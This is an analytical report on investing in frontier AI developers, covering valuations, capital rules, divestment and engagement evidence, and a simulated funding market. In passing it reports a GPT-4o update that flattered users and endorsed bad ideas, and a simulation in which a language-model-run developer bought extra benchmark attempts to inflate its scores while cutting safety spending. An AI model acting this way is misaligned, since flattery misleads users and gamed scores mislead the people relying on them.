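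Selection bias is harder to correct for in frontier AI than in venture capital. Cochrane could allow for missing results because he knew how many companies had closed or were still private. Today's frontier AI developers have all avoided catastrophe so far, and nobody has a list of developers that caused one from which to make a similar correction.

The lack of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence that the risk is low. Five developers over five years make 25 company-years without one. By the statistical rule of three, this shows with 95% confidence only that each developer's yearly chance of a catastrophe is below about 12%, and that assumes the models aren't becoming more dangerous.

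### Private valuations

Investors in private companies also have to decide how far to trust a company's reported value, which is usually the price of its newest shares multiplied by its total number of shares. Suppose a company has 100 million shares and has just sold 10 million of them at $10 each, so it reports a value of $1 billion. Buyers of the new shares are promised repayment first if the company does badly. If an ordinary share without that promise is worth only $7, the company is worth (10 million × $10) + (90 million × $7) = $730 million.

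*Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2019) used legal filings to make this adjustment for 135 American unicorns, private companies with reported values above $1 billion. Reported values were on average 48% above the paper's estimates of fair value, and 14 companies were overvalued by more than 100%. Ordinary shares were overvalued by 56%. After the adjustment, 65 of the 135 companies fell below $1 billion.

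In 15% of the companies, recent investors were protected by a guaranteed return if the company listed, and in 30% they ranked ahead of every other investor. Venture capitalists seem to know that the headline valuations are too high. Over 90% of those surveyed thought unicorns were overvalued, and those who had invested in one were just as likely to think so.

OpenAI's $852 billion valuation may need a similar adjustment, but outsiders can't tell without a prospectus. A fund that compares Anthropic's market price with OpenAI's private valuation may be comparing two different things. This part of the start-up experience is a good guide to frontier developers. A trustee considering a private developer should ask for the terms of its latest funding round before relying on the price.

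### Lending to small firms

A small firm may have no published accounts or credit rating, so banks traditionally relied on collateral and on knowing the owner. In the 1990s many banks began using credit scores for small loans, after analysts at the scoring company Fair Isaac found that the owner's personal credit history predicted well whether a very small business would repay.

Credit scoring expanded lending to small businesses. W. Scott Frame, Aruna Srinivasan and Lynn Woosley surveyed large American banks in 1998 and found that those that used credit scores devoted about 8% more of their portfolios to small-business loans. Allen Berger, Frame and Nathan Miller found in 2005 that the extra loans were riskier and more expensive on average, as one would expect if banks were reaching borrowers they had turned away.

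A lender can price a loan to a bakery with little idea whether that bakery will survive, because there have been thousands of similar borrowers before. It can also sell the ovens if the bakery defaults. The chips that secure loans to AI companies are weaker protection, since a serious accident could lower their price just as the borrowers defaulted.

### Capital charges and liquidity limits

Regulators require insurers and banks to hold a reserve, called a capital charge, against each type of investment, and don't expect them to predict which companies will fail.

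Solvency II, the European Union's rules for insurers, aims to ensure that an insurer could survive a year so bad that it should come only once in 200 years. Under the standard method, an insurer assumes that shares listed in developed countries fall by 39% and that most other shares, including unlisted ones, fall by 49%. Supervisors move both figures up or down by as much as ten percentage points, depending on how high the stock market is compared with recent years. The total capital an insurer must hold is less than the sum of the amounts for each risk, because the formula assumes that the risks won't all cause losses at the same time.

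Before Anthropic listed, a European insurer that directly owned €100 million of its shares would have faced a basic capital charge of €49 million. After the listing, the charge was €39 million. The listing made the shares easier to sell but did not change the models. The charge on an equal holding in an ordinary unlisted engineering company would also have been €49 million, because the formula has no category for the harm a company might do to the rest of the market.

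Banks follow a similar approach under Basel III, the international standard that countries are phasing in. A bank multiplies each investment by a risk weight and must hold capital of at least 8% of the result:

| Investment of $100 million | Risk weight | Minimum capital |
|---|---|---|
| Many small loans to small businesses | 75% | $6 million |
| A loan to a company rated BB+, as Anthropic is | 100% | $8 million |
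| Most listed shares | 250% | $20 million |
| Venture capital and similar unlisted shares | 400% | $32 million |

Loans to small businesses get the lowest weight even though each borrower may be weaker than Anthropic. The standard suggests that no single borrower should account for more than 0.2% of such a portfolio, so one failure has little effect on the whole. Regulators are using the same reasoning the Labor Department used in 1979. It works for small businesses such as bakeries because they seldom all fail for the same reason.

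American mutual funds face a limit instead of a charge, because their investors can withdraw their money on any day. The SEC bars a fund from buying more illiquid investments if the purchase would take them above 15% of its net assets. An investment is illiquid if the manager doesn't expect to be able to sell it within seven days without significantly moving its price.

Suppose a $10 billion fund holds a $1.2 billion stake in a private AI developer, or 12% of its assets. After an accident, its investors withdraw $3 billion, and the manager pays them by selling listed shares. The private stake is now 17% of what remains. If the remaining listed shares also fall by 30% and the manager has not yet marked down the private stake, that stake rises to 23% of the fund. Either share would breach the 15% limit, and the manager would have to report the breach to the fund's board and plan how to get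 back under the limit. The limit makes it more likely that investors can withdraw their money, but it doesn't reduce the loss on the developer. A fund could put more than 15% into a listed developer without breaching the limit, though other diversification rules might apply.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

| | Start-up | Small listed company | Frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
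| Loss history | Thousands of companies; failures make up about 32% of exits in the survey | Decades of prices, including those of companies that failed | A few years of sales figures, and no record of a catastrophe |
| Size | Often worth a few million dollars | Usually worth millions to a few billion | About $1.5 trillion for Anthropic at its offer price |
| Staging | Investors can stop after any round | Shareholders can usually sell on any trading day, though large stakes take longer | Some instalments, but computing purchases committed years ahead |
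| Investor control | Board seats, vetoes and often the power to replace the founder | Often one vote per share, so a majority can replace the board | Founders, trustees or a foundation usually have the last word |
| Correlation with the portfolio | Low for one company, higher for a whole fund | Moderate to high | High with chip and cloud companies, and an accident could hit most shares |
| Harm to outsiders | Usually local and limited | Usually limited, with exceptions such as pollution | Possibly far more than the company could pay |

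The comparison with small and early-stage firms works well for ordinary business risk. If Anthropic failed to earn enough from its models, its shareholders would lose money much as the backers of a failed start-up do, though its suppliers and lenders would suffer too. A trustee can deal with that possibility without knowing exactly how likely it is, by keeping the stake small, questioning the reported price and recording the reasons for buying.

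The tools investors use with small firms, such as keeping each stake small, fail when the danger is a catastrophe. Suppose a $100 billion pension fund puts $1 billion into 200 start-ups, $5 million in each. One failure costs it 0.005% of its assets, and if all 200 failed, it would lose 1%. Suppose it instead puts the $1 billion into a frontier developer, and an accident wipes out the developer and takes 10% off the fund's other shares, which are worth $60 billion. The fund loses $7 billion, of which only $1 billion comes from its stake in the developer.

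The risks start-ups face are not always independent of one another. Many start-ups kept their cash at Silicon Valley Bank, and in March 2023 its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. The government guaranteed all the deposits because officials feared the panic would spread to other banks. But the link between the companies was an ordinary bank run, which regulators had seen many times and knew how to stop.

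Some start-ups also harm people who never invested in them. Theranos, a blood-testing company, gave patients unreliable results and lost its investors hundreds of millions of dollars. The harm was serious but limited to the company's patients, and regulators could shut its laboratories. Damage from a frontier model could spread before anyone worked out its cause.

Venture investors usually treat a company as small until it has customers. But the danger an AI company poses depends more on what its models can do than on its age or sales. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, reportedly reached a valuation of about $32 billion the next year without selling a product. A pension fund using its usual categories would group it with new software companies, even though its stated aim is to build an AI far more capable than any human.

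In the 1960s the American government guaranteed part of the money in small business investment companies, which provided venture capital to young firms. Gompers and Lerner write that the guarantees encouraged these companies to take greater risks and eventually led to the sector's collapse. Taxpayers had agreed to bear some of the losses, but the outsiders who would be harmed by an AI catastrophe have not, and nobody has limited how much they could lose.

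## Whether granting or withholding capital changes what developers do

Some investors refuse to fund frontier AI developers, while others buy shares and press for safeguards. Both groups assume that their decisions can change how developers behave. Economists have tested that assumption mainly on polluting companies, and some of their findings apply to AI.

### How refusing to invest is meant to work

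When a fund sells a share on the stock market, another investor pays for it, and the company's bank balance stays the same. But if enough investors avoid the share, its price has to fall until others are willing to hold more of it. The company then gets less for each new share it sells, so new projects cost more to finance. Economists call this a rise in the company's cost of capital, the return that investors demand for their money.

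*The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (2001), by Robert Heinkel, Alan Kraus and Josef Zechner, models what happens when some investors refuse to own polluters. The remaining investors have to hold more of those shares, which leaves them less diversified, so they pay less for them. A polluter cleans up only if the boycott would otherwise lower its value by more than the cost of the cleanup. For a $10 billion company facing a $500 million cleanup, that means a fall of more than 5%. With realistic figures, no polluter in the model reformed until green investors controlled over 20% of the money. At the time, they controlled at most 10%.

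Two finance professors, Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, estimated an even weaker effect. A simplified version of the calculation is:

rise in cost of capital ≈ k · d · (1 − ρ²) · g / (1 − g)

Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that investors who boycott certain shares control under 2% of the money invested in US shares and avoid about a quarter of the market. If investors demand an extra 6% a year to own shares instead of safe bonds, and the correlation between the avoided shares and the rest is 0.93, the boycott raises the cost of capital by about 0.4 basis points (0.004 percentage points), compared with Berk and van Binsbergen's own estimate of 0.44 basis points. Under the same assumptions, the boycotters would need about 83% of the money to raise it by a full percentage point.

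When some investors sell their shares in polluting companies, the price falls only slightly. As a large group, these companies behave much like the rest of the market, so a small discount is enough to persuade other investors to hold more of them. *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (Advisor Perspectives, 2022) quotes Berk and van Binsbergen's explanation that the price falls substantially only when most investors sell, because the few who remain must then accept a badly diversified portfolio.

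They also found little change in share prices or cost of capital when companies entered or left the index tracked by Vanguard's social index fund, the largest of its kind. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*, Berk said that even a trade group's much higher estimate of the money in such funds implied a rise of only 8 basis points in the cost of capital.

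Li, Noh and colleagues contrast these findings with research by Niels Gormsen, Kilian Huber and Sangmin Oh, who found tangible financing gains for green firms.

### Why dearer capital might make things worse

Even if a boycott raised a harmful company's cost of capital, it might backfire. In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, Hartzmark and Shue (2026) measured how companies' emissions changed with their cost of capital. Brown firms' pollution became significantly worse after their cost of capital rose, while green firms' emissions barely changed when theirs fell.

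The Evidence-Based Investor reports that for each percentage-point rise in a brown firm's cost of capital, emissions were 6.2 tonnes higher per million dollars of sales. Other ways of measuring the cost of capital gave four to five tonnes. Green firms had little left to cut, since the average brown firm emitted 257 times as much per dollar of sales.

The likely reason is that a company short of money prefers projects that pay off quickly. Running an old plant harder brings in cash this year, while a cleaner plant may take a decade to pay for itself. A slump in sales could also explain part of the link, because it can raise both a company's cost of capital and its emissions per dollar of sales without any change in how it runs its plants.

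Safeguards also cost a developer money now and save it money later, so a higher cost of capital can discourage them. Suppose $1 billion of security work would save a developer an expected $1.8 billion in six years. At a 10% cost of capital, that saving is worth $1.02 billion today, so the work pays for itself. At 12%, it is worth $0.91 billion, and a developer that considered only its own profits would skip the work. A higher cost of capital would also discourage the next large training run, which might matter more for safety, but nobody has measured which effect would be stronger.

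Higher costs change a company's behavior more when it knows how to bring them down. Tomei and colleagues give the example of commercial property owners who responded to rising insurance premiums by installing new roofs and making other improvements to get better rates. A lender could similarly offer a developer a lower interest rate if outside evaluators confirmed that the developer had met an agreed security standard. A reduction of half a percentage point on a $10 billion loan would save the developer $50 million a year.

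### How often pressing from inside succeeds

*Active Ownership* (2015), by Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li, is based on a large investor's private records. Between 1999 and 2009 the investor made 2,152 attempts to persuade 613 American companies to change their governance or their environmental or social conduct. It succeeded in 18% of cases, typically after two or three contacts over about a year and a half.

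In the year after the investor first contacted them, the companies' shares returned 2.3 percentage points more than those of similar firms. The gain was 7.1 points for successful attempts, and there was no clear effect for unsuccessful ones. So pressing companies does not seem to have cost the investor's clients anything. However, the investor chose its targets and may have picked companies that were about to improve anyway, and it also kept the record of which attempts had succeeded.

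Companies were more likely to agree to investors' requests if they had a reputation to protect and could afford the change, and environmental and social requests succeeded more often when investors worked together. Anthropic presents itself as the careful developer and has plenty of cash, but its founders' votes leave investors little leverage over it. Success in the study also meant only that a company did what the investor asked, which for a developer could be publishing a report rather than making a model safer.

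### Whether developers still need the money

Estimates of boycotts' effects that are based on polluters concern shares that investors trade among themselves, but frontier developers have relied heavily on raising new money. Before Anthropic listed, it had raised $127 billion and OpenAI had raised $186 billion, according to PitchBook figures reported by DW.

Refusing to fund a project can stop it only if nobody else will fund it. Berk and van Binsbergen think refusal seldom stops projects that look profitable. They expect a funder to achieve more by paying for something useful that would otherwise lose money, such as safety tests that no customer will buy.

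Early funders probably mattered a lot. When Jaan Tallinn backed Anthropic in 2021, the company had no product to sell, and a few refusals might have kept it small. In November 2026, investors asked for seven times as many shares as it was offering. Even if bidders wanted only half of what they ordered, investors accounting for more than 70% of the remaining demand would have had to withdraw before any shares went unsold.

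A boycott of a single company should have a larger effect than a boycott of a quarter of the market, because one volatile company is harder for investors to replace. If investors with a tenth of all the money refused to own Anthropic, its cost of capital would rise by about 0.12 percentage points. This assumes that Anthropic makes up 2% of the market, that its yearly returns have a standard deviation of 60% and a correlation of 0.5 with other shares, and that investors want five extra percentage points a year for holding a market with a standard deviation of 16%. That rise would cut the value of a fast-growing company priced at 50 times its yearly payout by about 5.5%. At that discount, Anthropic would have raised about $6.6 billion less in November, roughly five weeks of its computing bill.

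Anthropic might have been able to continue its work even if the November sales had failed completely. Under the assumptions used earlier to estimate the cost of a delay, it would have had about $109 billion left after one year of flat revenue and $54 billion after two. But a failed offering would surely have alarmed its lenders and suppliers and made it harder to sign new computing contracts.

The companies that provide computing power are harder to replace than shareholders. If Amazon and Google stopped renting chips to Anthropic, it would struggle to find enough elsewhere at any price, but both profit from its growth.

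### Where restraint has come from

Several developers held back a model or added safeguards in 2025 and 2026. In each case below, a specific event or decision is enough to explain the change, without shareholder pressure.

| What the developer did | When | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model | April 2025 | Users complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas |
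| Anthropic tightened security and blocked more weapons questions for Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Its own tests could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons |
| OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT | September 2025 | The parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company |
| xAI stopped its Grok chatbot from undressing real people in photos | January 2026 | Users had made sexualised images of women and children, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok |
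| Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos | April 2026 | The company found that the model could exploit unknown software flaws |
| Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 | June 2026 | The American government ordered it to |

Investors may have raised some of these problems in private, but the xAI case suggests that they were not very worried. On January 6, while the scandal over the images was growing, the company announced that it had raised $20 billion. It restricted the feature about a week later, after governments had acted.

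Warnings from staff have not always brought visible changes either. An Anthropic spokesperson responded to the accusations Jacob Coxon made when he resigned by saying the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", City AM reported. Anthropic pointed to its existing tests and its policy on when to slow development.

### What followed the investors' letters

The letters seem to have changed little. SpaceX kept most of the terms that pension officials had objected to. Anthropic listed without the delay that Mark Levine and SOC Investment Group had wanted, and its founders' special share still has no fixed end date.

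These results are disappointing for investors who press from inside, but they are weak evidence that pressing never works. If each of five letters had an independent 18% chance of success, the rate in Dimson, Karakaş and Li's study, all five would fail about 37% of the time. Successful attempts in that study took about a year and a half on average, and the first of these letters is only about seven months old.

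Disclosure improved when the companies went public. In July, Cousins (2026) predicted in *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm* that listings would bring AI companies more accountability and scrutiny of their costs to society. Anthropic has since published its losses, its computing commitments and who can elect its directors. The law required most of these disclosures, regardless of what the letters had asked for.

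### When investors wanted more speed or profit

OpenAI's restructuring is the clearest case of investors changing a frontier developer. Investors who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not reorganise as a for-profit within two years. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion but said it could cut this to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, but the non-profit stayed in control, so the investors got only part of what they wanted.

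SoftBank asked OpenAI for a specific change by a specific date, and OpenAI stood to lose $20 billion if it refused. Levine's funds, by contrast, had only a tiny stake in Anthropic and no way of taking the money back. A large funder could attach safety conditions in the same way as SoftBank, for example by paying an instalment only after independent evaluators had tested a model. But it would have to be willing to lose the deal to a rival funder that asked for less.

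The need for money can also change a company's principles even if no investor sets conditions. In July 2025 Wired published a message in which Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He wrote that it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's funding round that September.

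Stock market investors can also punish companies that move slowly. In June 2025 Apple shareholders sued the company, claiming it had understated how long adding advanced AI to its assistant, Siri, would take. The complaint was about what Apple had told investors, not the delay itself, but it gives managers a reason to meet promised dates.

Investors don't always reward haste. Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day in February 2023, after an advertisement for Bard, the chatbot Google had hurried out to compete with ChatGPT, contained a factual error. Shareholders were probably worried about the mistake, which would be a reason for Google to slow down, but also about Google falling behind, which would be a reason to speed up.

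### A simulation with artificial funders

Researchers can't observe how the same developers would have behaved with different investors, but they can simulate it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates an AI industry to study benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. The simulation has six developers, a benchmark publisher, a regulator, a media outlet and 51 groups of customers. Venture capital firms, corporations, governments and foundations fund the developers.

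Each run covers 40 simulated months. Language models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6, make the decisions for the developers, the regulator and the funders. Each funder sees benchmark scores, market shares, recent accidents, press headlines and what other funders gave, then decides how to divide its money among the developers. Developers spend what they receive on research, safety and products. Funders do not see how a developer divides its budget, including how much it spends on safety.

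The researchers also ran a version with fixed rules in place of language models. Venture capital firms there score a developer by multiplying several numbers, including the growth of its market share and one minus its risk of an accident. The second number is 0.8 for a developer with a 20% accident risk and 0.9 for one with a 10% risk, so the riskier developer gets just as much money if its market share grows 12.5% faster and everything else is equal.

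Dave and colleagues' main results concern benchmarks. When publishers kept the test questions and scoring private, the gap between a model's scores and its customers' satisfaction shrank on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened on the other three. The researchers also removed the funders altogether, but the effects on how far one developer dominated the market were small or changed direction between runs, so they drew no conclusion.

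A small side experiment let developers pay the benchmark publisher for extra attempts and early access. In two runs with language models, one developer gained about eight percentage points of market share on average while spending a smaller portion of its budget on safety. Funders could read its higher scores as a sign of quality. Two runs are too few to show that this would happen regularly, even inside the simulation.

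The simulated funders are weak evidence about real ones, because Dave and colleagues decided much of their behaviour in advance. They assumed that money follows scores and press coverage, and classed this as a modelling choice without direct empirical support. They also instructed the government funders to prioritise safety and the venture capital firms to earn returns. Language models may also repeat descriptions of investors from their training data, and earlier research found that simulated people tend to vary less than real people. The researchers describe their simulation as a source of hypotheses and say it does not predict any real market.

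It also leaves out most of the ways real funders have influenced developers. Its artificial funders can't vote, sit on a board or make a payment conditional on a change in the company's structure, as SoftBank did. It has no stock market listings and no deals in which a cloud company exchanges computing power for shares.
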